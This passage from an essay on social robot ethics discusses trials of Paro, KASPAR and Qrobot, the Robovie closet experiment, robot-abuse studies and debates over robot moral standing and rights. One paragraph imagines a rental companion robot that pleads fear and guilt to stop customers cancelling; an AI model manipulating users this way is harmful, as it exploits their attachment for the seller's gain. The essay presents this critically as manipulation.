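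A possible drawback was that, in the first and fifth weeks, Paro's users showed more anger than residents in usual care. The videos suggested that most of this anger came from a few people and was not directed at the seal. Some had been interrupted, some were annoyed that other residents kept handling Paro, and some did not want the assistant to take it away.

The trial was larger and more rigorous than earlier Paro studies, but each person who scored the videos worked on only one group. A difference between scorers could therefore look like a difference between treatments, though the scorers agreed very closely when the researchers checked. Residents in usual care also had no visit from an assistant with something to show them, which may explain part of the advantage both seals had.

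Moyle and colleagues concluded that a soft toy may be an effective choice where money is short, and that Paro should not replace staff time. This matters for the Sharkeys' proposal because a regulator might reasonably ask why a home needs the robot when the toy does nearly as much for residents' mood, even if a manufacturer could point to small benefits over usual care.

Later reviews give a more favourable picture of Paro but mostly leave open whether a toy would have done as well, which a count of positive results does not show. *Increasing efficiency and well-being?* counts seven studies that found significant effects on well-being, including three on quality of life, three on mood and two on loneliness. Two other studies found evidence that Paro could reduce the need for medication.

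*Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia*, a 2021 review, includes a follow-up report from the Australian trial in which residents wore armbands that recorded their movement. It lists greater reductions in daytime and night-time steps and in daytime physical activity. Fewer steps at night may mean better rest, but less activity by day is not clearly good for an 85-year-old. *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people* describes a study of a ten-week Paro programme in which people with milder cognitive impairment and less agitation gained more. Its researchers recommended restricting Paro to people with low or moderate agitation. People with milder impairment are presumably also less likely to mistake the robot for an animal, so Paro may be least likely to deceive those who benefit most from it.

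### What the toy can and cannot show

The disabled seal had the same fur and face as the working one, and residents got the same visits with either seal. The extra looking and talking must therefore come from what Paro does when it is switched on. This gives some support to the participation view, because residents treated the working seal as more worth addressing.

But a working Paro both moves and responds, and the trial cannot separate the effects of the two. Movement alone can draw attention, just as people glance at a television when something moves on the screen. Affective coordination requires the seal's behaviour to depend on the resident's, so a better comparison would use a seal that replays movements recorded during someone else's session. Comparing how much residents talked to each seal would show whether the responses mattered or movement alone explained the result. The researchers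 also scored only the residents' behaviour, so their results do not show whether resident and robot adjusted to each other over time.

The similar effects of Paro and the toy on mood do not count much against participation either. A card game with a friend and a warm bath may calm someone equally, but only the game involves a partner. The similarity is a bigger problem for supporters of Paro who promise better moods than for Damiano and Dumouchel.

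The trial also doesn't settle the charge of deception, because nobody recorded what residents believed about the seal. Some may have thought even the deactivated seal was an animal, as some people with dementia think a doll is a baby. Anyone who would ban Paro for creating such beliefs needs to explain why dolls should be allowed, and the Sharkeys' concern with consequences is a better basis for answering that than Turkle's objection to simulated feeling.

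### A seal with no world

Dumouchel has since objected, in the 2025 interview with Huby and Ervas, that Paro "has no world", a problem that does not depend on whether its feelings are real. A dog watches a passing fly or fetches a stick, so a person's bond with a dog involves other things that both attend to. Paro has no interest in anything beyond its programmed interactions, so a person's relation with it contains only the two of them. Dumouchel calls this a "relation of pure sociality".

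Dumouchel's worry comes from the French thinker René Girard, who held that people learn what to want by imitating one another. When imitation becomes too intense, people can forget what they both wanted and fixate on each other. Dumouchel's extreme example is violence, in which people become obsessed with an enemy and forget everything else. Nobody is likely to feel that way about a robot seal, but someone might withdraw from everything except the robot. This milder danger is close to Turkle's fear of isolation, although Dumouchel reaches it without calling the relationship an illusion.

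Dumouchel's remedy is to give robots an objective they can pursue together with people. Shibata once told him that he wanted his next robot to have no purpose, so that it could serve any purpose through social interaction. Dumouchel finds the idea interesting but thinks Paro may have gone too far in this direction, almost to the point of being "a glorified teddy bear".

This is a limit on design, and it comes from Dumouchel, one of the main critics of the constraint view. He reaches it by considering what a relation with Paro lacks, whereas the Sharkeys apply an existing rule about deception. The limit may be too strict for people in the last stages of dementia, who can no longer throw a stick or follow a game. Parents and young babies also spend a lot of time simply responding to each other's faces and voices, and nobody thinks this is bad for them. But a baby soon begins to share an interest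 in objects, and the parent has a life outside the exchange.

Other people can supply some of what Paro lacks. In a 2013 trial by Hayley Robinson and colleagues, care home residents shared the seal and talked to one another more when it was present than when the home's dog was there or when neither was. The Australian residents each had Paro to themselves during sessions, and Moyle and colleagues found no significant difference between the robot and the toy in how much residents used them to engage with other people.

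## KASPAR and the search for rules through experiment

Dumouchel thinks a social robot needs an objective it can pursue together with people, and unlike Paro, KASPAR has one. KASPAR is a humanoid robot about the size of a small child. Researchers at the University of Hertfordshire developed it and use it to help autistic children practise playing and communicating with others. It illustrates what Damiano and Dumouchel would put in place of predetermined rules, because its makers have kept changing it since 2005 in response to what happened when children played with it.

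### Who is playing with the child

The engineers built the first KASPAR around a shop-window dummy of a two-year-old, as Wood, Zaraki and colleagues (2019) explain in *Developing Kaspar*. The robot's simplified face can form a few clear expressions, and later versions respond to touch. Teachers suggested further changes, and the robot can now hold a spoon or a toothbrush. Nursery staff say this has encouraged some children to eat.

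ISRCTN's *Feasibility study of an randomised controlled trial* (2017), the public registration of a British trial, describes a course of therapy. Each child first has two 15-minute sessions to get used to the therapist and the robot, in a room with a one-way mirror so that parents can watch. Six weekly sessions of up to 20 minutes follow. The therapist picks games to suit the child, all of which involve imitation, taking turns and joint attention (attending to the same thing as someone else). KASPAR might raise an arm and wait for the child to copy it before the therapist takes a turn.

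An operator controlled everything the first KASPAR did. *Extending Robot Therapy for Children with Autism Using Mobile and Web Application* describes therapy in Macedonia and Croatia in which a paediatrician ran the robot from a remote keyboard or a computer, using recorded speech and programmed movements.

The Hertfordshire team did try full autonomy with the second KASPAR, which played a collaborative game using game controllers strapped to the players' arms to sense their movements. Children worked together better after a series of these games. But children with greater difficulties could not take part, because they needed someone to adjust the game during play. The team went back to partial autonomy, in which the robot handles some responses and an adult stays in charge.

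Damiano and Dumouchel note that KASPAR's range of affective coordination "can be quite large" for a robot, but much of that range comes from the adult operating it from a keyboard. If KASPAR waits for a shy child before speaking, it's probably because the adult noticed the shyness. A session like this is better evidence that a robot can help a child relate to an adult than that the robot is a partner in its own right.

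### What the trials found

Irvine, Mengoni and colleagues, in *Study to investigate the effectiveness of using a humanoid robot (Kaspar)*, report the results of the British trial. They randomly assigned 38 recently diagnosed children, aged 5 to 10, to play games with KASPAR and a therapist or the same games with a therapist alone. They mainly wanted to find out whether a larger trial would be practical, and concluded that it would.

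Five of the 19 children in the KASPAR group dropped out (26%), compared with two of the 19 in the other group (10%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. One child left because KASPAR made them anxious. Families and clinicians said older and more able children found the sessions less engaging, and some of the older ones asked for something other than nursery rhymes.

The evidence that KASPAR improves behaviour is weak. For one outcome, problem behaviours at 22 weeks, the 80% confidence interval for the difference between the groups excluded zero. This is a less strict test than the usual 95% interval, and the researchers measured several outcomes, so the result justifies little more than running a bigger trial.

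There is more evidence on similar robots. Kouroupa, Laws and colleagues (2022), in *The use of social robots with children and young people*, pooled seven randomised trials with autistic children and found that robots improved social functioning by about 0.35 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.61). They found no clear emotional or motor benefit, though very few trials had looked for one. *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, a later review, pooled five trials with 151 autistic children. Its estimate is higher, at 0.45, but the interval runs from −0.52 to 1.42, so the true effect could be a large benefit or a harm.

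Some recent trials are larger. EMJ's *Robot-Based Therapy for Autism Shows Promise* describes two, published in 2025, with 69 and 63 children. In both, therapy with a robot produced results equivalent to those of standard therapy, and in the first the children were also more engaged. Neither trial had a group that went without therapy, which the researchers acknowledged (The Baltimore Sun, 2026), so some of the children's progress might have happened anyway. Hedrih (2025), in *Robot-assisted therapy improves communication in autistic children*, reports another trial, in which children who worked with robots improved more than those with a human therapist.

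Robots like KASPAR probably help some children practise particular social skills, perhaps about as well as a therapist does. Damiano and Dumouchel want experiments to help work out how robots ought to behave, but a trial that compares a robot with a therapist provides little evidence about that.

### Synthetic ethics as a procedure

Damiano and Dumouchel named synthetic ethics after the synthetic method in science, in which researchers try to understand something by building a version of it. They have not published a manual, but the work they describe comes to roughly this:

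1. Ethicists join the designers at the start, while the team is still deciding what the robot is for.
2. The team tries the robot with the people who will use it.
3. It studies how the people and the robot affect each other, including conduct that nobody planned.
4. It writes rules for that robot in that use, specific enough for engineers to apply.

A different robot, or the same robot with different people, requires a new inquiry. The aim is to "discover new rules as needed" rather than judge each new machine by a finite list. People should also learn something about themselves from the experiments, such as how their choices and values change when they live with robots.

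Damiano and Dumouchel say they draw partly on Aristotle's *phronesis*, translated as prudence or practical wisdom. It is the ability to see what a particular situation calls for. Aristotle compared ethics to medicine and navigation, where general rules are not enough and the practitioner has to judge what suits the occasion. A doctor already knows that health is good, but still has to examine the patient to decide what to do. Damiano and Dumouchel emphasise openness to the unexpected and close attention to what is new.

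KASPAR's designers have worked in a similar way without using the name. In 2009 they gave the third version a torso joint so that it could turn away when a child hit it. KASPAR cannot walk off, so turning away showed the child that hitting was unwelcome, and the team used it to teach children about appropriate touch. Huijnen, Lexis and colleagues (2017), in *How to Implement Robots in Interventions for Children with Autism?*, drew up requirements for KASPAR with autistic people, parents and professionals.

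Other decisions applied values that people already held and did not need an experiment to discover. The engineers covered the robot's neck joints with transparent material so that children and adults could see that KASPAR was a robot and not a small child. The British principle of transparency is based on the same value.

### Two related methods

Rajaonah and Zio (2022), in *Social Robotics and Synthetic Ethics*, propose a protocol for studying older people with a social robot. Researchers would watch without taking part, hold group discussions and hand out questionnaires. Combining these methods makes sense because an observer may notice something a resident wouldn't mention, and a discussion may reveal that a resident who looked content was only being polite.

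Rajaonah and Zio want to learn how such encounters could produce ethical expertise in both the person and the robot. They borrow the term "ethical know-how" from the Chilean biologist Francisco Varela, who thought that people mostly act well through a practised readiness to respond rather than by reasoning from principles. Their article proposes a method but reports no results. Researchers applying it would have to distinguish ethical expertise from a bad habit the person and the robot had both developed.

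Johanna Seibt, a philosopher at Aarhus University in Denmark, has developed a method called Integrative Social Robotics. Its developers design the interaction rather than the robot, and they involve researchers from the humanities and social sciences throughout. Unlike synthetic ethics, the method begins with the value rule that social robots may do only what humans should do but cannot.

The method has produced at least one distinctive application, which Seibt and her colleagues call fair proxy communication. For example, a job applicant speaks through a remote-controlled robot that conceals their sex and age. Interviewers should ignore both but often can't, so the robot satisfies the rule. It is less clear that KASPAR does, because the therapists in the British trial played the same games without it. KASPAR would satisfy the rule if some children could cope with its simple, repeatable expressions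 but not with a human face.

Seibt's wider project has also brought the disciplines together. In the preface to *Social Robots with AI*, Seibt, Fazekas and Quick (2024) report that about half of the session talks at that year's Robophilosophy conference presented joint work on design by technical researchers and people from the humanities or social sciences. The first step of synthetic ethics, getting ethicists into the design team, is evidently possible. The last step, in which the team writes the rules, has produced fewer results.

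### When should KASPAR withdraw?

The therapists might want a rule for when people should take over from KASPAR, because a robot that a child likes could either prepare the child for human company or become a substitute for it.

The most relevant evidence comes from Qrobot, a penguin-shaped desktop robot sold to families in China. In *Engagement Is Not Transfer*, Meng, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied 40 autistic children aged 5 to 9 who already had one at home. Half kept the robot for eight weeks, while the parents of the other half put it out of sight. The table gives average scores before and after.

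| Measure | Kept the robot | Put the robot away |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation to seek and enjoy company | 35.1 to 30.2 | 32.8 to 41.2 |
| Reading emotions from pictures of eyes | 13.8 to 13.3 | 13.8 to 16.6 |
| Empathy | 37.4 to 34.9 | 34.8 to 40.6 |
| Anxiety, as rated by a parent or guardian | 37.8 to 32.6 | 40.4 to 40.2 |

Children who kept the robot became less anxious but less interested in people. Those who lost it did better on the other three measures, and their anxiety hardly changed. The final differences between the groups were statistically significant on all four measures. One boy who lost his robot began bringing picture books to his mother and asking her to read. Another boy, who kept his robot, could answer its questions about emotions but seemed confused or indifferent when his sister cried.

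These results don't establish that the robot held the children back. The adults knew which group their child was in, and they provided every score in the table except the one for reading emotions. In 11 of the 18 families that put the robot away and finished the study, the adults also reported doing more with the child, such as reading or playing outdoors, which may explain the difference between the groups. Qrobot was also available at home every day, whereas KASPAR is used in short sessions led by a therapist.

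KASPAR's team can still use this result, but they first have to decide what the robot is for. The Qrobot results support leaving the robot in place if its purpose is to keep children calm, but they support a handover if its purpose is to make other people easier to deal with, which is KASPAR's stated purpose. A draft rule might have the therapist take over some of KASPAR's turns once a child has taken turns with it in two consecutive sessions, and remove the robot when the child plays the same game happily with a person. If the child becomes distressed, the robot would return and the handover would slow down.

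The team would then try the rule with some children while others continued as before. A few weeks later they would check how the children played with people and how anxious they were. If the handover left children more anxious and no more sociable, the team would drop the rule. They should also ask the children, and autistic adults, who might notice things the scores don't show, such as whether a child joins in with others because they enjoy it or because they are afraid to refuse.

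### Can an experiment justify a rule?

At some point in that process, the team decided that getting on with people mattered more than being calm, and they did not get that judgment from observation alone. A trial can show that children smile, calm down or stop asking for the robot, but deciding what to do about those results also requires a standard. Damiano and Dumouchel use two standards, human flourishing and the "sustainability" of communities that people share with robots. This supports the constraint side's reply that they rely on values people already hold.

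Dumouchel has made a similar complaint about a large online survey by other researchers, which collected 39.61 million decisions about whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable accident. He dismissed it as essentially a market survey about the acceptance of a dangerous technology. A trial that recorded only how happily people lived with a robot would be open to the same criticism. The children who kept Qrobot gave it an average of 98 out of 100 for ease of use.

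Sustainability is a weaker standard than flourishing, because bad arrangements can last. Most of the families who kept Qrobot used it daily or almost daily, and they could presumably have continued for years. But people disagree about what flourishing involves. An autistic adult might say that a calm child alone with a robot is doing fine, and that the pressure to be sociable is mainly for other people's benefit.

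I think the best reply is to accept that the general values come first but deny that they are enough. We can't derive the rule for the handover from "flourishing" alone, just as we can't derive the right dose of a medicine from "health". This fits Aristotle's view that good character sets the aim and practical wisdom works out how to achieve it. The Qrobot study suggests that a child can become calmer without becoming readier for company, so someone now has to choose between values that had not seemed to conflict. Watching children can also change how people understand the values. A team that had equated flourishing with sociability might give calm more weight after seeing how much some children dreaded the handover.

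Experiments are still useful, but only if their results can count against the robot. The team needs to say in advance what would be a bad result, since otherwise it could describe almost any outcome as a new form of flourishing. Damiano and Dumouchel make this harder when they write that the dangers of social robots are not "a cause for rejection" but research questions in need of solutions. Sometimes the right conclusion is that these people should not have this robot. An ethicist on the design team, whose salary may depend on the project, is badly placed to say so.

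Experiments also need some rules of their own before they start, because nobody would want researchers to discover the need for those rules by running trials without them. A research ethics committee approved the British KASPAR trial in November 2016, months before the first child enrolled. Meng and colleagues let children stop at any time and asked guardians to watch for lasting distress.

Bianchini and Datteri instead doubt that Damiano and Dumouchel's procedure is really the synthetic method. A scientist using that method builds a hypothesis about a living thing into a robot and compares the robot's behavior with the living thing's. A difference is evidence against the hypothesis. Damiano and Dumouchel, however, put a robot among people and study the people. Bianchini and Datteri find this interesting but think it needs its own methodology, and they leave open what such experiments can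 establish about moral or political matters.

Researchers using the synthetic method test their success against the living thing they are modelling. KASPAR's team has nothing comparable to check against when it asks whether a handover went well, so it has to rely on a judgement about what is good for the child. Damiano and Dumouchel's 2020 article gives the team little guidance, since it does not follow any case from trial to rule.

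### Politics and joint work

Dumouchel still recommends prudence and a case-by-case approach, but in his 2025 conversation with Huby and Ervas he put more weight on politics. He said that treating a problem as ethical often hides the political choices in it, and that ethical discussions can exclude some people's views or enforce norms that have no clear foundation.

KASPAR illustrates the point, although Dumouchel does not use it this way. Asking when the robot should withdraw assumes that someone has already decided to provide one. ISRCTN notes that parents often report long waits for a diagnosis and are dissatisfied with the help available. EMJ presents robots as a way to reach places with few specialists, but in the British trial a therapist was present whether or not the child had KASPAR, so the robot did not relieve a shortage of therapists. Whether a health service should buy robots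 or train more therapists is a question about public money, and a design team could study KASPAR for years without raising it. Who gets to decide whether autistic children need training in sociability is also a political question.

Dumouchel concludes that philosophers can contribute to these decisions but have no monopoly on the truth about them. This seems right, but calling a choice political doesn't provide a standard for judging it, since voters in a fair vote could still choose a cheap robot over what the children need.

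He sees less danger of concentrated power in robots like KASPAR than in chatbots, because KASPAR interacts with a few people in one place while a system like ChatGPT answers millions. That contrast was reasonable for a robot that a paediatrician controls from a keyboard, but it is weaker for robots that run on a large company's model, such as Google DeepMind's, because one update could change how all of them behave.

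Dumouchel also wants engineers to design machines for joint work with people. He takes the idea of a "joint cognitive system" from the automation researchers David Woods and Erik Hollnagel. A surgeon and a computer system that guides an operation form a joint system because they share a task. The person in such a system should be able to understand why the machine gives a particular answer, what it will do next and how to stop it. Dumouchel adds that fully automatic machines take power away from workers, while joint systems depend on the workers' competence. A company's choice of which kind to build is political and economic.

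Dumouchel's example of failure is the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after automatic software repeatedly pushed the nose down. He says the pilots could not override the software. They could in fact cut power to the motor it used, but Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manual, and the first crew had no way of knowing what was wrong. This supports his main point, that the machine and the people did not share the information they needed.

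KASPAR's history also supports keeping a person involved, since full autonomy made the robot useful to fewer children. Dumouchel explains that a person is needed because an artificial system acts on a model of the world and cannot take account of anything its designers left out. If a fire alarm goes off next door and a child freezes, KASPAR may register only that the child has stopped playing, but the therapist can hear the alarm.

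The requirement that a person can understand and stop the machine came from experience in cockpits and workplaces, not from sessions with KASPAR. It is a predetermined norm for any child who has yet to meet the robot, and a good one, but it mostly empowers the therapist. The child has no keyboard to control the robot, and may be able to show that they have had enough of the game only by turning away, leaving the room or hitting the robot.

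## Robovie and the mistreatment of robots

KASPAR turns away when a child hits it, and its designers use that movement to teach children about touch. Critics of the constraint view disagree about whether hitting a robot can also wrong the robot. Psychologists have studied people's views on this question by having them watch someone mistreat a robot and then asking what they think.

The best-known robot in this research is Robovie, a talking humanoid on wheels from the Advanced Telecommunications Research Institute in Japan. According to WNYC Studios' *I, Robovie*, children in Seattle met it in 2007, after members of a psychology laboratory had seen a film in which a robot ends up in a closet. The laboratory members wondered whether such a robot was more like a broom or a person.

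### The closet experiment

Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012), in *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now*, studied 90 children, 15 boys and 15 girls each at ages 9, 12 and 15. Each child spent about 15 minutes with Robovie. The robot shook hands, talked about an aquarium, asked for help moving a ball, and complimented the child's shoes but got their colour wrong. When it asked for a hug, 94% of the children gave it one.

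A second experimenter came in during Robovie's guessing game with the child and told the robot to go into the closet because nobody needed it any more. Robovie objected that this was unfair because it had not had enough chances to guess. The experimenter replied that Robovie was only a robot and that the game didn't matter to it. Robovie said this hurt its feelings. At the closet door it said it was scared of the dark, but the experimenter led it inside.

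An operator controlled Robovie throughout, partly because the robot could not have done all this alone and partly to give every child nearly the same session. An interviewer later told the children that another child suspected a person at a computer was in control, and 81% said that the other child was wrong.

The interview lasted 50 minutes. The table gives the percentage of children who made each judgment.

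| Judgment | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robovie has feelings | 67 | 70 | 43 | 60 |
| Robovie can be my friend | 83 | 87 | 60 | 77 |
| Robovie was right that stopping its turn was unfair | 90 | 100 | 73 | 88 |
| It was not all right to put Robovie in the closet | 57 | 70 | 37 | 54 |
| Robovie should get paid if it teaches all day | 50 | 50 | 24 | 42 |
| Robovie should have a vote in US presidential elections | 53 | 27 | 20 | 33 |
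| A person cannot own Robovie | 13 | 20 | 10 | 14 |
| A person cannot sell Robovie | 17 | 12 | 3 | 11 |

For comparison, 98% of the children said it would be wrong to put a person in the closet, and all of them said it would be fine to put a broom there. Kahn and colleagues applied a stricter test of moral judgment. A child had to say that shutting Robovie away was wrong, that it would still be wrong in a country where people did it all the time, and that the reason was fairness or harm to Robovie. 31% met all three conditions for Robovie, compared with 74% for a person.

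Most of the children thought of Robovie as a possible friend, but few objected to somebody owning or selling it. The 15-year-olds were more sceptical, answering an average of 5.6 of the 14 moral questions in the robot's favour, compared with 8.6 for the younger children. Eight of the 90 children scored high on the moral questions but fairly low on the questions about Robovie's mind and friendship with it. The group is small, but it suggests that someone can condemn the treatment of a robot without being convinced that it has feelings.

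Some of the answers are hard to interpret. Kahn and colleagues asked the children to imagine aliens arriving on an Earth with no people left, only robots like Robovie. In that story, 63% objected to the aliens selling the robots, though only 11% had objected to a person selling Robovie. The children may have been defending the robots or objecting to aliens taking things from Earth. Four in five also objected to the aliens crushing the robot for scrap, but a child might also object to crushing a good car. Kahn and colleagues raise this kind of doubt about earlier research with a robot dog.

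The session also encouraged children to treat Robovie as somebody. Early on, an experimenter disagreed with the robot about where a coral came from and then conceded that the robot was right. The study had no comparison group in which Robovie went into the closet without protesting, so we can't tell how much of the children's response came from the protest and how much from the fifteen minutes before it. Over half the children later said that putting Robovie in the closet was wrong, but at most 4% spoke as the experimenter led Robovie away. Their silence is only weak evidence that they didn't mean what they said later, since a child may well keep quiet in front of an unfamiliar adult.

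Most importantly, the robot seemed to speak for itself, but in 2007 its speech came from an operator and a script. The children's answers are evidence of how children respond to a machine that pleads convincingly, not that the robot had anything to plead for. A robot that runs on a large language model could now improvise the plea, so some families may encounter something like the closet scene at home.

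### Adults and videos of robot abuse

Adults also react to the mistreatment of a robot, even one they have never met. *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) and *Whether We Care, How We Reason* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) appear to report the same experiment with 201 adults. Each participant watched one of three roughly 35-second videos. In one, a person breaks the legs off a spider-like robot, one at a time. In the other two, people laugh at a two-legged robot or a humanoid while kicking and pushing it until it falls.

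Viewers reported more anger about the two-legged robot (average rating 4.2) and the humanoid (4.1) than about the spider (3.0). Software that analysed their faces through a webcam detected the most anger in those who watched the two-legged robot, which viewers rated the eeriest. The 2025 paper concludes that eeriness strengthens the urge to protect a robot.

This conclusion goes beyond the data, because the videos differ in what the people do as well as in what the robot looks like. Several viewers thought the spider's legs were being broken to test whether it could still walk. Laughing at something while kicking it over looks like bullying, whatever the thing is. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would need to film the same person doing the same thing to each robot.

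Many participants directed their disapproval at the people in the video. One asked, "If you bully a machine, would you bully a child?" Another wrote, "I did feel bad, but that robot has no feelings." Those who saw the spider mostly thought that property law was protection enough. Opinion on the other two robots was less settled. The 2026 paper groups participants by their answers to a questionnaire on moral values. Among those who gave relatively more weight to loyalty, authority and purity, roughly 40% wanted some legal protection for robots. Those who gave more weight to care and fairness often wanted protection only under certain conditions, such as robots becoming sentient. These differences in reasoning come from the researchers' interpretation of written answers. In the statistical analysis, participants' values did not significantly change how the type of robot affected their responses.

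People can treat robots more harshly than their stated views suggest. In 2008 Christoph Bartneck and Jun Hu described an experiment, modelled on Stanley Milgram's obedience studies, in which they asked participants to give a robot electric shocks. The participants had fewer qualms than people have about shocking a person. Yang and colleagues also cite studies in which people were less willing to switch off a robot that seemed agreeable and intelligent. In brain-imaging research they cite, watching someone abuse a robot produced a pattern of activity like that for a human victim, but weaker.

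Designers can learn from such findings which robots will arouse sympathy, and legislators can learn what the public would support. The findings bear on the moral standing of robots only if that standing depends in some way on how people respond to robots, as Coeckelbergh and Gunkel think it does.

### The argument from relations

Their social-relational approach can be set out in four steps.

1. On the usual view, a being has moral standing because it has some inner property, such as consciousness or the ability to suffer.
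2. Nobody can observe such a property directly in another being or prove which property is the one that matters.
3. In practice, people have given and refused standing according to how they lived with a being.
4. So people should stop waiting for proof about a robot's inner life and ask how they should respond to the robot in front of them.

Step 1 describes most of the debate about animals fairly. Step 2 is true, and robots make the problem worse. Harris (2022) recalls in *The History of AI Rights Research* that the philosopher Michael Scriven proposed in 1960 that someone should teach a robot English, teach it not to lie and then ask whether it had feelings. But it is hard to know whether the robot has learned not to lie. When Robovie said that its feelings were hurt, it was speaking a line that researchers had written.

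Uncertainty about what others feel comes in degrees. A dog has nerves like ours and yelps when someone treads on its paw, which is good, though not conclusive, evidence of pain. With Robovie the evidence points the other way, since anyone who knew about the operator could explain the plea without assuming that the robot felt fear. Someone who believes that moral status depends on a being's properties can still act on the balance of evidence and give the benefit of the doubt in close cases.

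For step 3, Coeckelbergh starts from a gap between what people believe about robots and how they treat them. Owners of Pleo, a toy robot dinosaur, know it is a machine, but they take care not to drop it and talk to it as they would to a pet. He thinks the usual view, that this is just a mistake, explains nothing and dismisses the experience of people who live with such robots. People's relations with animals have also shaped how they treat them. Many societies protect dogs and eat pigs, though nobody has shown that pigs suffer less.

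That example can also support the opposite conclusion, that people have treated pigs unfairly. History raises the same difficulty. By Coeckelbergh's own account, Western societies extended moral standing to slaves, women and some animals by arguing that they had the relevant properties. Those arguments conflicted with the social relations of the time. If moral standing depended only on such relations, an abolitionist in a slave society would have been wrong about what slaves were owed.

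He answers that relations are not a new set of facts from which to infer a being's standing. He is most interested in the relation between a being and the people deciding about it, including the language and habits they bring to the decision. Calling a robot a "mere machine" is one way of seeing it, and he denies that this way is automatically correct. He accepts that some ways of seeing are better than others, but wants people to work out which in particular situations.

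Step 4 draws on the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who held that ethics begins when the face of another person calls for a response, before anyone has established what that person is like inside. Levinas had only humans in mind. Coeckelbergh leaves open whether a robot could have a "face" in this sense, and he does not claim that people should treat robots as others. He asks that people who live and work with robots help answer the question. This is close to synthetic ethics, though Damiano and Dumouchel would investigate the question experimentally. Puzio (2024), in *Not Relational Enough?*, asks whether robot ethics has gone far enough in this direction, and whether it has rethought ideas such as agency and responsibility to suit relations with non-humans.

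### Relations made to order

Companies can design robots to provoke the responses this approach relies on. Suppose a firm rents out a companion robot by the month. When a customer cancels, the robot says it is afraid of the warehouse and asks what it did wrong. After a year with the robot, the customer may feel that returning it would be a betrayal. Kahn's team needed only 15 minutes and a few lines of dialogue to persuade half the children that shutting a robot in a closet was wrong, and a company has more time and a financial motive.

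Coeckelbergh could say that this relation is bad because somebody designed it to exploit the owner. He would be right, but his judgment would depend on a rule against manipulating people, which doesn't come from the relation between the owner and the robot. The social-relational approach needs a rule of this kind to distinguish relations that deserve respect from sales techniques, and the British principle against deceptive robots is already one.

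More seriously, if a being's standing depends on how others relate to it, a hermit has less standing than a popular neighbour, and a despised minority may have hardly any. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel want to widen moral concern, and nothing in their work suggests that they would accept this result, but their approach needs something to prevent it. One solution would be to say that the ability to suffer always gives a being standing, however others feel about it, and that relations can only add to what people owe it. But standing would then depend partly on an inner property, which the approach was meant to avoid.

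This matters for robots as well. In the video experiment, viewers felt less for the spider than for the robots that walked on two legs. If engineers one day built a spider-like robot that could suffer and a humanoid that could not, people who relied on these feelings would probably comfort the humanoid and pull the legs off the spider.

Another objection is that projecting feelings onto a robot does not give it moral standing. A child may grieve for a lost teddy bear, and decent adults take the grief seriously without thinking that anyone has wronged the bear. The same goes for an adult who feels bad about a kicked robot. Coeckelbergh is right that such feelings are not stupid, and they may even be a sign of good character, but they can be reasonable even if nobody owes the robot anything.

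### The case against robot rights

A right is stronger than standing because it gives others a definite, enforceable duty. Philosophers discussed rights for robots long before anyone sold a social robot. Scriven imagined societies for the prevention of cruelty to robots, and in 1964 Hilary Putnam wrote that the problem of the "civil rights of robots" might arrive faster than anyone expected. Putnam was mainly interested in what robots could teach us about how to talk about humans. Harris finds that academic discussion of robot rights has since grown exponentially, although researchers have often seemed unaware of one another's work.

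The cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane, the design researcher Jelle van Dijk and the law professor Frank Pasquale reject robot rights entirely in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* (2024). They argue that a robot is not the kind of thing that can have rights or lack them. It is an artefact through which people act, whereas a human is a living body with needs and a life among others. In their view, people who expect machines to become persons usually start by picturing the human mind as a computer. They also argue that the debate draws attention away from people whom AI systems already harm, such as those under automated surveillance and badly paid data labellers. They expect that robot rights would in practice serve the companies that own the robots, which could use those rights to resist regulation.

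The metaphysical argument works best against people who infer a mind from computation. It has less force against Coeckelbergh and Gunkel, who also reject the idea that the mind is a hidden inner thing and do not claim that robots have minds. Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale can answer that the relations in question are really relations among people, with the robot as a medium. This describes Robovie well, since the child was dealing with an operator and the people who wrote the script as well as with a robot.

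Gunkel points out in *Robot Rights* (2018) that a right need not be a human right. Lawyers distinguish several kinds of rights, and a being could have one kind without the rest. A law might forbid people to torment robots in public without giving robots wages or a vote. The children in Seattle drew similar distinctions when they defended Robovie's turn in the game but accepted that somebody could own it.

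The argument that concern for robots distracts people from the treatment of workers is hard to assess. Concern for animals has not obviously had that effect, and concern for robots need not either. But legislators have limited time, and a debate about whether a robot has feelings makes a better news story than one about data labelling.

The legal argument seems the most convincing of the three. If a robot had a right not to be destroyed, somebody would have to enforce it, most likely the manufacturer, which would have an interest in keeping every unit running on a paid subscription. Critics of electronic personality raised a related worry about liability. A legislature could appoint an independent guardian instead, but for present robots, an ordinary rule about how people may behave would give robots the same protection without a guardian and leave the duty with people.

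### Violence that counts as simulated

Damiano and Dumouchel complain that calling a robot's responses fake makes violence easier to excuse. Their argument, set out in steps below, does not depend on giving robots rights or attributing feelings to them.

1. If a robot's affection is only simulated, so is its suffering.
2. If its suffering is only simulated, violence against it is only simulated violence.
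3. Simulated violence hurts nobody, so there is nothing wrong with it.
4. But some violence against robots clearly is wrong.
5. So a view that stops at "simulated" gives the wrong answer.

Dumouchel and Damiano give the example of sex robots for acting out rape. Dumouchel objects that such a product encourages the real crime and makes it seem banal. Damiano holds that the act is not a simulation, because it takes place in a real social setting.

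Step 3 is the weak point. Turkle thinks that simulated love is never love, but this does not commit her to step 3. Burning an effigy hurts nobody, but a crowd that burns one outside a family's house wrongs the family. Similarly, someone can believe that a robot feels nothing and still condemn a violent product because it expresses contempt for a group of people or puts them in danger. Dumouchel's own objection is of this kind and does not require the robot to be a partner.

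The argument does succeed against people who use the word "simulated" to end the discussion. Whatever happens inside the robot, the person really kicks it and may really enjoy it. Damiano and Dumouchel also plausibly explain why kicking a robot differs from kicking a toaster. A robot that flinches and pleads draws its user into an exchange through affective coordination, and to keep kicking it the user has to override a response that a toaster never arouses. This would not make the robot a victim, but it might make the violence a worse thing for the user to practise, which is the concern of a much older argument.

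### Cruelty as a habit

Immanuel Kant thought animals did not matter morally in themselves. Monash Lens' *Is it OK to kick a robot dog?* explains that he condemned cruelty to them because he thought people who abused animals would develop "cruel habits" and then treat humans badly. Some philosophers now apply this reasoning to robots, and others have applied it to violent video games.

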